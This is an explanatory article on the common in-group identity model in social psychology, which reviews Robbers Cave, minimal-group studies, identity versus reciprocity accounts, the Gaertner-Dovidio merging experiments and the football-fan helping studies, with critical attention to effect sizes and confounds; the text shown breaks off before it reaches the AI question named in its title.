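# The common in-group identity model: reducing bias between groups by redrawing them as one, and whether it applies to people and AI systems

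## Bias between groups and what the model predicts

The common in-group identity model is a theory in social psychology about how to reduce bias between groups. Samuel Gaertner of the University of Delaware and John Dovidio, then at Colgate University, published it with three colleagues in 1993. According to the model, people treat members of another group better once they see that group and their own as parts of one larger group. An in-group is a group that a person counts as their own, and an out-group is one they don't belong to. Intergroup bias is treating the in-group better than the out-group, such as by giving its members better ratings, more money or more help.

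Gaertner and Dovidio take it as given that people favor their own group, and they look for ways to change who counts as part of it. The larger group, such as a university or a nation, is the superordinate group, and the original groups inside it are subgroups. This approach makes most sense if bias consists mainly of warmth toward one's own group, because that warmth can extend to newcomers, whereas hostility would first have to go away. In *Ingroup love or outgroup hate* (1999), Marilynn Brewer argued that bias often does take this form. People can discriminate simply because they prefer their own group. She saw little reason to think that attachment to one group inevitably, or even commonly, comes with hostility to others, as many theorists had assumed.

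### Where the theory came from

An older explanation traced bias to conflicts of interest. In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) reported the Robbers Cave study, a field experiment at a boys' summer camp. The boys came from similar families and did not know one another beforehand. They formed two groups in isolation, and the researchers then set the groups against each other in contests that only one side could win. Insults and hostile acts followed. When the staff brought the groups together for good meals, a movie and fireworks, the boys traded more insults. Hostility fell only when the staff arranged a series of superordinate goals, which both groups badly wanted to reach and neither could reach alone. After cooperating on one task, the boys split back into their old groups, and they made lasting peace only after several such tasks. The idea that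 shared goals reduce hostility comes from this study.

Conflict between groups is enough to produce bias, but bias can also arise without it. In the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran minimal-group experiments, which divided people by a trivial or random distinction. In one version, participants estimated the number of dots on a page and then heard that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators". Each participant then divided money between pairs of other people, whom they knew only by code number and group. Group members never interacted, and participants could not award money to themselves, yet they gave more to their own group. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, found that fairness influenced these choices, but that the clearest influence was participants' wish to put their own group as far ahead as possible, even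 if that meant giving up other advantages. Someone with that wish would choose 9 for their own group and 5 for the other over 12 and 11. Billig and Tajfel later found the same favoritism when they told participants that they had assigned the groups at random. Critics suspected that participants were doing what the experimenter seemed to want. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, replied that only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that these few did not always act in line with it.

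Tajfel and Turner explained bias between groups with social identity theory. They defined a person's social identity as the part of the self-image that comes from the groups the person belongs to. They assumed that people want to think well of themselves, that groups carry good or bad connotations, and that people judge their own group by comparing it with relevant others, so people will want their group to come out ahead on whatever is being compared. In the minimal-group experiments, the groups could be compared only on money. Bias should also depend on what a group cares about, and Turner found some support for this when 144 male undergraduates judged their own and a rival group's discussion. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence was important for them, showed more bias than science students, who did not. The same motive is a problem for any attempt to merge groups. If people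 want their group to be distinct and better, an identity that absorbs it may feel like a loss, which psychologists call distinctiveness threat.

Turner and other colleagues developed the cognitive side of this work into self-categorization theory, which they published as a book in 1987. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) explains that people can place themselves at several levels of inclusiveness: as a human being, as a member of some group of humans, or as a unique individual. Which level becomes active depends on accessibility (how readily a category comes to mind) and fit (how well the category matches the differences people see around them). For example, department fits well if everyone from sales argues one way in a meeting and everyone from engineering argues the other. Once a category is active, people see themselves and others less as individuals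 and more as interchangeable examples of the group's prototype, the set of attributes they take to define it. Turner and colleagues named this depersonalization. The levels are the useful part for Gaertner and Dovidio, since two people who belong to different groups at one level may belong to the same group at the level above. A later critique, known as in-group projection, addresses the separate problem of whose traits make up the prototype of that higher group.

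### The chain and its four representations

In the model, as Dovidio and Gaertner describe it in *Reducing Prejudice*, the conditions of contact between two groups alter how people represent the groups in their minds, and this representation then alters stereotypes, feelings such as empathy, and behavior such as helping. The conditions include whether the groups cooperate, how similar they seem, whether the surrounding norms are egalitarian, and what experience people bring with them. A common fate can also change how people represent the groups, as can a reminder of a membership that everyone already shares, such as a school or a company.

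Sherif and colleagues explained the change in the boys by the change in how the groups' goals were related. Gaertner and Dovidio added the middle link. They expect a joint task to work partly because it changes who counts as "we". Cooperation can also improve attitudes in other ways. People may bring their opinions into line with their friendly conduct, or come to associate the other group with the pleasure of success. Because a fall in bias after cooperation fits several theories, a test of the model has to measure whether people see the groups as one.

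The model has four representations. *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, by Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a Black student at Colgate University introduced himself in one of four ways, and his words can illustrate the four representations. Suppose a White student at Colgate meets him.

If a Black student at Colgate describes himself to a White student there as "a Black person", the White student may see two groups, "we" and "they". Gaertner and Dovidio expect this view to maintain bias. If he calls himself "a Colgate student", the White student may think of them both as Colgate students without thinking about race, which is the one-group representation. "A Black Colgate student" suggests a dual identity, in which the two racial groups remain distinct and also belong to one university. If he calls himself "a unique individual", the White student may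 see two individuals and no groups.

Recategorization means coming to see members of two groups as members of one larger group, so it includes both the one-group representation and the dual identity. Decategorization means coming to see them as separate individuals.

Dual identity doesn't quite fit the theory behind it. Turner and colleagues assumed that levels of identity compete, so that when one becomes more prominent the others fade, but a dual identity needs two levels to be prominent at once. Dovidio and Gaertner think people can manage this, and they cite research on bicultural identity, which can contribute to the well-being of people in minority groups. They also had a practical reason to allow for dual identity, because threats to a group's distinctiveness can make prejudice worse and people often don't want to give up their original group.

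### What should move, and how to measure it

The model distinctively predicts that recategorization and decategorization reduce bias in different ways. Recategorization should raise ratings of the former out-group, because its members now benefit from being seen as "us". Decategorization should lower ratings of the former in-group, whose members lose that benefit when they are seen as individuals. Gaertner and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing intergroup bias*, tested this prediction by merging or dissolving small laboratory groups.

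Researchers usually compute bias as a difference:

bias = average score for the in-group − average score for the out-group

A positive number means favoritism toward the in-group, and zero means equal treatment. Dovidio and colleagues describe an experiment on helping that provides example figures. Participants first belonged to groups of supposed overestimators and underestimators. The researchers then led them either to think of everyone as one group or to keep thinking of two. Each participant heard a recording of a woman, from either their original group or the other one, who could not finish an important project because of illness. Participants could agree to put up posters to recruit volunteers for the project.

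| Condition | Posters for a member of the original in-group | Posters for a member of the original out-group | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 4.83 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| One group | 3.08 | 3.92 | −0.84 |

Dovidio and colleagues fairly conclude that the one-group condition showed no bias against the original out-group. Bias fell by 3.42 posters. Help for the out-group rose by 1.67, as the model predicts, but help for the in-group fell by 1.75, which looks more like the effect that Gaertner and Dovidio assign to decategorization. The averages do not show whether that fall was more than chance. Still, the bias scores alone make the experiment look like a cleaner confirmation of the model than it is, because they do not separate a rise in help for the out-group from a fall in help for the in-group.

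### The rival proposal: keep the groups distinct

In 1986 the social psychologists Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown recommended nearly the opposite. In their proposal, called mutual intergroup differentiation, the groups cooperate but stay visibly distinct, and each has its own part in the work. One group might write a report and the other illustrate it. Each can then be good at something, and admit that the other is good at something else, without competing over which group is better.

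Their main argument is that if a person comes to like a member of another group but has stopped thinking of her as a member, the liking has no obvious way to spread to the rest of her group after the contact ends. Research on stereotypes is consistent with this. Dovidio and Gaertner themselves report that people who meet someone atypical of a group tend to treat that person as a special subtype and keep the general stereotype. They also report that cooperation reduces bias when people see the groups' contributions as different or complementary, which is close to what Hewstone and Brown advised.

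The Robbers Cave study does not settle the choice between the two proposals, though writers on shared identity often start from it. Sherif and colleagues observed that during the joint tasks each group expected the other, as a group, to contribute its share. The boys became friendlier toward the other group but still saw it as separate from their own.

Dovidio and Gaertner accept the point about generalization and use dual identity to address it, since people who remain aware of the original groups can extend their good feeling to members they have not met. This makes their proposal similar to mutual differentiation, except that dual identity also requires people to feel that they belong to a common group, beyond having a good working arrangement between the two groups.

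### Shared identity or expected favors

All of this assumes that people favor the in-group because they identify with it. *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* compares this account with another, based on reciprocity, that affects what a shared label could be expected to do. On the identity account, favoritism is a preference, because people who identify with a group feel its interests as partly their own and so put more value on good outcomes for its members. On the reciprocity account, people help members of their group because they believe the group will return the favor and that a bad reputation inside it would harm them. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues called their version bounded generalized reciprocity. Imagawa and colleagues (2026) summarize it as the view that favoritism is a by-product of cooperation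 within groups, which a long evolutionary history of group living encouraged, rather than the result of a drive to treat outsiders badly.

Yamagishi's team noticed that participants in the original minimal-group experiment could not award money to themselves but did receive awards from others. Anyone who expected group-mates to favor one another therefore had a reason to do the same. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes how the team repeated the experiment in two forms. One copied the original, while in the other, participants knew they would receive a fixed sum whatever anyone else decided. Favoritism appeared only in the first. A simple preference for the in-group does not easily explain this result, because it should produce favoritism whether or not a favor can be returned.

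A single experiment of this kind could mislead, and the best broad check is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled experiments in which people could give up something of their own to benefit someone else. It measured favoritism as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Overall d was 0.32, a small to medium effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision toward an in-group member would be more cooperative than one toward someone outside the group about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias.

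Comparing types of situation helps in assessing the two explanations. In situations like the dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other only receives it, the giver has nothing to gain from the other's goodwill, and d was 0.19. In situations like social dilemmas, where each person's result depends on what the others do, d was 0.42. Favoritism was stronger when both people knew they shared a group than when only one did. This fits the reciprocity account well, since people have little reason to expect special treatment from someone who does not know they share a group. Favoritism was also stronger when both sides chose at the same time and so had to guess what the other would do.

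So expected returns seem to account for much of the difference between situations, but some bias remains when no return is possible. Supporters of the identity account can cite the 0.19 as evidence for their view. Supporters of reciprocity can answer that people follow a rule of thumb about groups out of habit, even where they gain nothing by it. The result about mutual knowledge can also be disputed. *Beyond Reciprocity*, a preprint on trust, argues that common knowledge of a shared identity increases the value people place on trusting the in-group for its own sake, beyond any gain they expect from it.

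The pooled evidence supports Gaertner and Dovidio on one point, whichever account is right. Balliet and colleagues found that the gap in cooperation came from favoring the in-group and not from working against the out-group, as Brewer had argued it could. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found that the odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other person belonged to the in-group. Favoritism appeared in every country, and in most of them generous people discriminated more than selfish ones. The bias in these games seems to be generosity directed mainly at the in-group, which a more inclusive group identity might extend to people who had been outside it.

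Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) challenged the minimal-group experiments themselves in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*. They had people allocate money without forming any groups. Participants knew only the other person's result in the same small task, such as a choice between two paintings or the toss of a coin. Participants gave on average 43.1 percent more to someone whose result matched their own, according to Open Forum's *Heads or tails we hate you*. If a match alone is enough, some of what psychologists have credited to group membership may be a response to similarity. But in Billig and Tajfel's earlier study, random assignment to groups produced more discrimination than similarity between individuals did. If similarity is the cause, a common label could still help because it gives people one more thing in common, though not for the reason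 Gaertner and Dovidio gave.

The identity and reciprocity accounts also lead to different advice for bringing two groups together. If a shared identity is enough to reduce bias, a new name for the combined group might help a little by itself, even where members never depend on one another. But if bias falls only when people expect favors in return, the name helps only as a sign that the other side will now return them, so both sides have to know about the name and need something from each other. Experiments that unite groups through a joint task introduce shared identity and mutual dependence together, so a drop in bias is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

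## Laboratory experiments that merge two small groups

Gaertner and Dovidio tested the idea in the laboratory before they named the model. In 1989, Gaertner et al. recruited 360 students from a psychology course at the University of Delaware. They ran 60 sessions of six students each, half with men and half with women, and divided each six into two groups of three. They created artificial groups because members of existing ones, such as Black and White students or fans of rival teams, arrive with opinions about each other. These students had no reason to prefer one trio to the other except that they belonged to it.

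### The winter survival experiment

Three students reported to each room for what looked like two unrelated studies. Taped instructions asked them to imagine that their plane had crashed in the woods of northern Minnesota in mid-January. They had to rank ten items salvaged from the plane, including a gun, a newspaper and a can of shortening, by how much each would help them survive. Replicas of the items lay on the table. Each student worked alone for two minutes. The three then made up a name for their group, talked for up to five minutes and agreed on a ranking.

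Participants then heard on the tape that they would discuss the problem again for ten minutes with another group that had been working on it, and that good solutions could win money. From this point, the sessions followed one of three conditions, with 20 sessions in each.

| | One group | Two groups | Separate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | One table, with the two trios in alternate seats | One table, with each trio on its own side | Six tables around the room, with backs to the center |
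| Name | A new name for all six | The two original names | A nickname for each person |
| Task | Agree on a single ranking | Explain each trio's earlier ranking to the other trio | Describe one's own ranking in turn |
| How to qualify for a $10 lottery | Beat another group of six, supposedly in another building | Beat the other trio | Beat the other five people |
| News of the result | Before the ratings | After the ratings | After the ratings |

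In the one-group condition, the experimenter also announced that the two trios had merged. In the separate-individuals condition, each student first spent a short time alone in a cubicle working out a new personal ranking.

Afterwards the students rated each of the other five from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them and on how honest, cooperative and valuable to the discussion they were. They also reported whether the six had felt like one group, two groups or separate individuals. About 72 percent in the one-group condition chose "one group", 80 percent in the two-groups condition chose "two groups", and 68 percent in the separate-individuals condition chose "separate individuals". The arrangements mostly worked, although students in the two-groups condition still felt somewhat like one group. On average, they rated the feeling of being one group 3.72 out of 7 and the feeling of being two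 groups 4.35. Students in the one-group condition gave the feeling of being one group an average of 5.37.

### Which ratings moved

Averaged over the four qualities, the ratings came out as follows.

| Condition | In-group | Out-group | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 |
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 |
| Separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 |

Even students in the two-groups condition rated the other trio 5.31 out of 7, so the experiment concerns a modest preference for their own group and has little to do with hostility.

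With the two-groups condition as the baseline, any fall in bias splits into two parts:

fall in bias = rise in out-group rating + fall in in-group rating

For one group, bias fell by 0.23 + 0.09 = 0.32. About seven-tenths of the reduction came from higher ratings of the other trio. That rise was statistically reliable, but the small fall in ratings of the student's own trio was not. For separate individuals, bias fell by −0.19 + 0.41 = 0.22. Ratings of the student's own trio fell by 0.41, as the model predicts for decategorization. Ratings of the other trio also fell, which Gaertner et al. had not expected, so bias shrank only because ratings of the student's own trio fell more.

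Merging raised liking for the out-group from 4.90 to 5.31 and left liking for the in-group almost unchanged, which is very close to the prediction. Cooperativeness was an exception to the average pattern. Out-group ratings rose by only 0.07 while in-group ratings fell by 0.20, so most of the fall in bias on that quality came from the in-group. This is odd, because all six people in these sessions really were cooperating, and it is a reason not to treat the seven-tenths as fixed.

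Neither method clearly reduced bias in ratings more than the other, since the difference between 0.17 and 0.27 could easily be chance. But the merged students rated everyone more highly than the separated students did. They also rated the conversation more highly, averaging 5.67 on scales such as friendly, close and trusting, compared with 4.99 for the separated students. This is some reason to prefer merging the groups for anyone who wants the two sides to keep dealing with each other.

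The students also named the person they would elect as leader if the crash were real. Merging the groups reduced bias in this choice, but treating students as individuals did not, although it had reduced bias in what they reported about one another. The share who chose someone from their own trio, including themselves, was 62 percent with two groups, 44 percent with one group and 65 percent with separate individuals. Self-votes account for part of the last figure, since about a quarter of the separated students voted for themselves, compared with 9 percent of the merged ones. Among students who voted for somebody else, the pattern was the same, at 53, 37 and 54 percent. Two of a student's five companions came from the same trio, so someone who ignored the old groups would pick one of them 40 percent of the time.

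Gaertner et al. suggest that the separated students may have had less idea how members of the former out-group would lead, because they never saw it working as a group. Alternatively, the students may have expected a leader to look after the leader's old trio, and voted to protect themselves. This second explanation is the reciprocity account on a small scale, since a student could vote that way without feeling any warmer toward their own old trio.

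### Too many changes at once

The table of conditions also shows the experiment's main weakness, which is that seating, names, task, reward and the timing of good news all changed together. Gaertner et al. did this deliberately, because they wanted a strong effect on how students saw the six and weren't trying to find out which feature mattered most. So any of those features might have reduced bias directly, with little contribution from the students' sense of being one group.

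One possible explanation is that only the merged students knew they had won when they rated one another, and people who have just won may feel generous. Gaertner et al. seem justified in replying that a good mood should have raised ratings of the original in-group too, and it didn't.

The pattern of ratings that separates recategorization from decategorization doesn't separate recategorization as clearly from Sherif's explanation, in which attitudes follow from whether people help or hinder one another. A member of the other trio helped the student to win in the merged sessions but stood in the way in the two-groups sessions. Members of the student's own trio were helpful in both. Someone who simply likes helpful people would therefore rate the out-group higher in the merged sessions and the in-group about the same, and this is what happened.

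The six members of the merged group also had a rival group in another building. This new out-group may have contributed to their unity, and the questionnaire included no questions about what they thought of it.

Comparisons within a single condition avoid this problem. Every student in a condition had the same kind of seating, task and reward, so these cannot explain differences in how united the six felt. Among the merged students, those who felt more strongly that the six were one group rated the former out-group higher (a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and showed less bias (−0.18). Both relationships are weak; the first accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings. In the separate-individuals condition, students who felt more separate rated their old trio lower, but this relationship disappeared when Gaertner et al. compared whole sessions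 instead of individual students.

Earlier experiments had changed fewer things at once. In a 1986 study, Gaertner and Dovidio had both trios cooperate on the survival problem and varied only the seating. When members of the two trios sat in alternate seats, they felt more like one group and showed less bias in their votes for a leader, though bias in liking showed only a tendency in the same direction. Gaertner et al. also cite a 1978 experiment by Worchel and colleagues, in which cooperating groups showed more bias when their laboratory coats were different colors than when they matched. Sherif's explanation does not easily account for that result, because the color of a coat does not help anyone win. The seating result is harder to interpret, because people can more easily get to know someone they sit beside.

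With manipulations this strong, the students might also have worked out what the researchers wanted and gone along with it. When Gaertner et al. asked them afterwards to guess the purpose of the study, no one came close.

### Taking cooperation apart

Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990), in *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, tested whether the effect survived without cooperation. They again brought two groups of three together, but independently varied whether the surroundings suggested one group or two and whether the groups cooperated. In the sessions without cooperation, students sat face to face but had no discussion and no shared or competing goals.

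Bias was still lower when the surroundings suggested one group. This is better evidence for the model than anything in the 1989 experiment, because the participants had neither helped nor hindered one another. In practice, groups in conflict are often unwilling to cooperate, but a sense of common membership might make them more willing if it can be established first.

In the other half of the experiment, the students' surroundings suggested two groups. Cooperation made these students feel more like one group and reduced their bias. Gaertner and colleagues argued from a statistical analysis that the students' new view of the groups reduced bias, mainly by making the former out-group more attractive. The experiment therefore supports both Sherif's view that cooperation helps and the middle link that Gaertner and Dovidio had added to his explanation.

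The 1990 experiment rules out cooperation and news of success as rival explanations. But to suggest one group or two, the researchers still changed several features together, much as they had in 1989, so a skeptic could still attribute the result to the features themselves, such as who sat beside whom.

Cooperation also combines separate elements. People who cooperate usually talk to each other, and they usually win or lose together, which psychologists call common fate. In 1999 Gaertner et al. varied these two elements separately. Interaction reduced bias in the students' ratings. Common fate was instead associated with less bias in their facial reactions as members of the two groups made their contributions, when the groups were interacting. People have less control over their facial expressions than over the ratings they give, so common fate may have changed something that the students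 had not noticed or would not have reported on a questionnaire.

They also asked how interaction worked. It set off several processes at once, including decategorization, but the most important was that students came to see two subgroups within a larger group, a view called the dual identity. The 1989 questionnaire had no option for this, because students could describe the six participants only as one group, two groups or separate individuals. Some of those who gave middling ratings to both "one group" and "two groups" may have meant a dual identity.

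Gaertner et al. acknowledge that the result is consistent with Hewstone and Brown's proposal as well as their own, since both predict that cooperating groups will remain distinct. The result does suggest that researchers have to work to produce a fully merged group like the one in 1989, which had a new name and mixed seats. Students who only talked and worked together seem to have kept their old groups while adding a new one, much as the boys at Robbers Cave kept theirs.

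### From ratings to behavior

Favorable ratings are easy to give and may not match behavior. When Dovidio and his colleagues pooled studies of White Americans, they found a correlation of only 0.32 between racial prejudice and discrimination against Black people. They cite that figure to explain why they went on to measure what people do.

The poster experiment, in which merging removed the bias against the original out-group, was one of these attempts. It appeared in 1997 in *Extending the Benefits of Recategorization* and used much the same procedure as in 1989. Merging also reduced bias in ratings and in self-disclosure, which is how much people were willing to reveal about themselves.

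Participants believed that the woman who needed the posters had taken part in an earlier session, so she was not one of the six people at the merged table. Hewstone and Brown had doubted that goodwill would spread in this way, but here participants extended at least some of it to a stranger from the other category. This was a small step, though, because they heard the tape during the same visit to the laboratory and had only just learned about the category.

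Self-disclosure, here the willingness to confide in a former out-group member, matters because it is the middle step in a sequence that Gaertner et al. suggested in 1989. They suggested that a shared identity might at first produce only a shallow liking, which would then lead to more personal conversations, and that these would give people a lasting impression of one another as individuals. Recategorization and decategorization could then be stages of one process, with the common group coming first. The 1997 experiment gives this idea some support, but it did not run long enough to test the last stage.

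The evidence that participants' sense of being one group explained the fall in bias was also weaker for helping and self-disclosure than for the ratings. This fits the poster counts, where about half of the reduction in bias came from participants helping the in-group less.

Other psychologists tested the idea on shared resources, where a group does badly if its members each take what is best for themselves. In 1984 Kramer and Brewer reported three experiments with a total of 172 students. Each student sat at a computer and drew points from a pool apparently shared with five other people. The aim was to collect as many as possible while making the pool last. Some of the other people did not exist, and the researchers made up the reports of how much the group was taking.

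In the first experiment, some students believed that the study compared residents of their small community with people from other areas, which put all six users of the pool in the same group. Others believed it compared young people with the elderly, which divided the six. In the second experiment, the invented members were economics majors, and in the third, the researchers used common fate to create the larger or smaller group. In all three, people showed the most restraint when the larger group was prominent and the pool was running out.

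Most of the objections to the 1989 experiment don't apply here. In the first two experiments, no one shared a table or a name with the other users or heard that the group had won, and the conditions differed in little more than the description of who was taking part. Kramer and Brewer concluded that even a minimal basis for a common identity increases cooperation. But each person's result depended on what the others did. A student might spare the pool because he cared about the group (the identity account), or because he expected people in his own group to spare it too and thought restraint would not be wasted (the reciprocity account). The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

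These experiments also compared only a common label with a divisive one, so they can't show whether the common label helped or the divisive label did harm. Wit and Kerr (2002), in *"Me versus just us versus us all" categorization and cooperation*, added a third condition. Participants chose among their own interest, that of their subgroup of three, and that of all six people. The experimenter described the session as involving six individuals, two groups of three, or one group of six. People contributed more at whichever level the description mentioned. Contributions to the fund for all six were highest when people thought of themselves as one group and lowest when they thought of themselves as two.

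The six individuals therefore fell in between, so both labels seem to have had an effect. Perhaps surprisingly, loyalty to a subgroup was worse for the whole group than individualism. Someone who gives to her own group of three may feel that she has already been generous.

In two further experiments, Wit and Kerr increased contributions to the common fund without renaming anyone. Contributions rose when the members of either subgroup stood out as individuals. They also rose when a second division cut across the first, so that some people from different subgroups were on the same side of the new division. A common identity is therefore one of several ways to protect the interest of the whole group. When it works, part of the effect may come from weakening the old boundary rather than from attachment to the new group.

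A common category can also backfire when groups make decisions as groups. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization* (2005) compares groups with individuals, because groups tend to compete with one another more than individuals do. In its second experiment, putting both sides in the same category made both individuals and groups more likely to cooperate, but it also made groups more likely to compete. Cooperation and competition can both increase if fewer participants choose a third option, such as refusing to deal. The subtitle, *The paradox of expected cooperation*, suggests that groups may compete because they expect the other side to cooperate and can gain by taking advantage of it. Competition did not increase in the first experiment, so the effect is not well established. Still, most of the experiments in this line measure what one person thinks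 of another or gives to a common fund, and they may not predict what two committees would do.

### What groups a few minutes old can show

Much of the case that a sense of common membership reduces bias, and does not merely accompany the reduction, rests on mediation analysis. The 1990, 1997 and 1999 experiments all use it. Suppose that cooperation is the cause, the one-group rating is the proposed middle step and bias is the result. The researcher estimates how much cooperation changes the one-group rating (a), how much bias changes with each point on that rating when cooperation is held constant (b), and how much effect cooperation has left over (c′). In a simple linear model the total effect, c, is

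c = c′ + a × b

To use invented numbers, if cooperation raises the one-group rating by 1.5 points and each point goes with 0.2 less bias, then a × b is 1.5 × −0.2, or −0.3. If the total effect of cooperation on bias is −0.4, three-quarters of it passes through the one-group rating.

The researchers decided which students would cooperate, so they can read a as cause and effect, but they did not control how united each student felt, so b is only a correlation. A student who happened to like the other trio might well report afterwards that the six had felt like one group, in which case the liking produced the feeling. A lively conversation could also have raised both. The formula would give much the same numbers in either case. In 1989 the students answered questions about the groups and about their members at the same sitting, so their answers cannot establish whether the feeling or the liking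 came first. The 1990 sessions without cooperation are therefore stronger evidence than the mediation analysis that came with them, because in those sessions the researchers changed how the groups looked and bias fell.

The merging experiments also provide less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would, because mostly the same team ran them, using similar trios and tasks. The work on shared resources is valuable partly because other researchers did it, using a different method.

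The experiments with trios show convincingly that changing where people see a group boundary can shift their ratings within minutes. They can't show how long the shift lasts. In the 1989 experiment, the students filled in their questionnaires right after the discussion and then went home.

The participants also had very little to give up. Each trio lost only a name it had invented during the same session. The two sides were equal in size, had no quarrel and stood to lose at most a place in a lottery. Distinctiveness threat had little chance to appear under these conditions, so its absence is not evidence that a church, a profession or an ethnic minority would merge as easily. Gaertner et al. acknowledged that in some settings it would be hard or undesirable for people to give up their earlier groups entirely, and suggested that it might be enough to keep both the original groups and the shared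 one in mind. Their example was a family, whose members think of one another as parents and children while still thinking of themselves as one family.

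## Experiments with sports fans, schoolchildren and national publics

Researchers can seldom merge groups that exist outside the laboratory, such as supporters of rival teams, or immigrants and the native-born, so in many experiments they draw participants' attention to something the two groups already share.

### Fans at a stadium

In the first experiment of *Changing Interracial Evaluations and Behavior* (Nier, Gaertner and colleagues, 2001), White participants met a Black or a White person who was secretly working for the researchers. They met either as members of the same group or as separate individuals. Participants rated the Black person more favorably when they had met as members of the same group.

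The second experiment took place outside the University of Delaware's football stadium before a game against another university. Black and White interviewers asked fans who were about to go in if they would answer questions about the food they liked. The fans' clothing showed which university they supported, and the interviewers wore a hat from one university or the other. Dovidio and colleagues give the share of White fans who agreed, because too few Black fans took part for their answers to be informative.

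| Interviewer | Hat of the fan's own university | Hat of the rival university | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 59% | 36% | 23 points |
| White | 44% | 37% | 7 points |

The 23-point difference was statistically reliable, but the 7-point difference was not. When the interviewer wore the rival hat, White fans agreed about equally often for Black and White interviewers, so there was no racial gap to close. When the interviewer wore the shared hat, their agreement rate was 15 points higher for Black interviewers than for White ones. This complicates the use of the experiment as evidence that a shared identity reduces racial bias, which is how people often cite it. The model predicts that out-group members gain from a shared membership, but it doesn't explain why fans would favor them over interviewers who share both their race and their team.

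Gaertner and Dovidio's other research suggests one reason for the jump to 59 percent. They had found that White people sometimes help Black people more than they help other White people, and argued that this depends partly on whether a refusal could be explained by something other than race. A White fan could blame a refusal on the interviewer's rival hat, but not when the hat matched the fan's team. This would not explain why Black interviewers in rival hats did no worse than White ones. The interviewers also knew which hat they were wearing, and may have asked more warmly when it matched.

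People at the stadium could see that a Black interviewer in a Delaware hat was both Black and on Delaware's side. They didn't have to forget about race, so the situation was closer to a dual identity than to the one-group representation.

### An injured stranger

Answering questions about food takes very little effort. In *Identity and Emergency Intervention*, Levine, Prosser and colleagues staged an accident to see whom people would stop to help when they didn't know anyone was watching.

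Researchers used posters at Lancaster University in England to recruit supporters of any team in the Premier League, the top division of English soccer. They then invited only Manchester United supporters, without telling them that other teams' supporters had been left out. United's great rival is Liverpool, from a city 30 miles away, and supporters of the two teams have occasionally fought outside stadiums.

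In the first experiment, 45 male students took part one at a time. Each answered questions about why he supported his team and how strongly he identified with its other fans, then set off alone for another building to watch a video. On the way he saw a man jog down a grass bank, slip, grab his ankle and shout in pain. The man worked for the researchers and wore a Manchester United shirt, a Liverpool shirt or a plain sports shirt. Three hidden observers recorded whether the student stopped to offer help.

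The second experiment staged the same accident for 32 Manchester United supporters, but changed what came before it. The researchers told these students that the study was about football fans in general and about the good side of being one, because most research concentrates on hooliganism. The questionnaires asked what they shared with other fans of the game. Among the students who noticed the accident, these numbers helped:

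| Identity the questionnaires brought to mind | Manchester United shirt | Liverpool shirt | Plain shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester United supporter | 12 of 13 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
| Football fan | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 9 |

Students who were thinking of themselves as Manchester United supporters helped the man in the United shirt more often than the man in the Liverpool shirt, by 62 percentage points. The gap was only 10 points when students were thinking of themselves as football fans. About three-quarters of the change came from a 40-point rise in help for the man in the Liverpool shirt, and the rest from a 12-point fall in help for the man in the United shirt. These results are closer to what Gaertner and Dovidio predicted than those of the laboratory poster experiment, where only about half of the fall in bias came from helping the out-group more.

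The man in the plain shirt did not benefit, as four of 12 students helped him in the first experiment and two of nine in the second. Thinking about football fans extended the students' in-group to Liverpool supporters, but not to a person who showed no interest in football. It did not make the students more helpful in general. A common identity can therefore greatly benefit the two groups it joins without benefiting a third, and a study that measures only the two groups would not show this.

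The first experiment also supports Brewer's view that bias is mostly favoritism toward the in-group. Students helped the rival Liverpool supporter about as often as they helped the man in the plain shirt. But the experiment took place in a calm setting, a car park on a university campus, and Levine and colleagues suggest that hostility might appear near the stadium on match day.

The experiment with the injured man is also a useful test of the reciprocity account. He could not have known that the student supported the same team unless the student happened to be wearing its colors. Favoritism in economic games is weaker when only one person knows about the shared group, yet 12 of 13 students helped. Supporters of the reciprocity account could still attribute the students' help to habit.

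These famous experiments are very small. The most important comparison is between 3 of 10 and 7 of 10 students helping the Liverpool supporter. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a gap at least that large would occur about 18 percent of the time even if the questionnaires had made no difference. The evidence that the gap between the two team shirts shrank is somewhat stronger. Within the second experiment, Levine and colleagues report a probability of 0.037 for the difference between the Liverpool and plain shirts, but the exact test gives about 0.07.

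The comparison is also between two separate experiments, and the researchers randomly assigned which shirt each student saw, but not which identity each student was led to think about. Students in the second experiment identified less strongly with Manchester United, at about 3.9 on a five-point scale compared with 4.5 in the first. They may have been milder supporters from the start, who would have helped a Liverpool fan anyway. Levine and colleagues think the scores more likely dropped because these students answered that questionnaire late, after thinking of themselves as football fans and learning that the accident was part of the study.

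The researchers left out 13 students who apparently didn't notice the accident, seven of whom had passed the man in the Liverpool shirt. This could have biased the results, because the observers knew which shirt he was wearing, and it is hard to tell from a distance whether someone has missed a person or is ignoring him. But if all 13 count as not helping, the figures for the Liverpool shirt become 3 of 15 and 7 of 12, and the overall pattern stays the same.

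### Children in mixed classrooms

In schools, researchers have run experiments close to the original trio experiment, using groups that matter outside the experiment. Rita Guerra and her colleagues, including Gaertner, ran several such experiments with White and Black children in Portugal. Most of the Black children came from families with roots in Africa.

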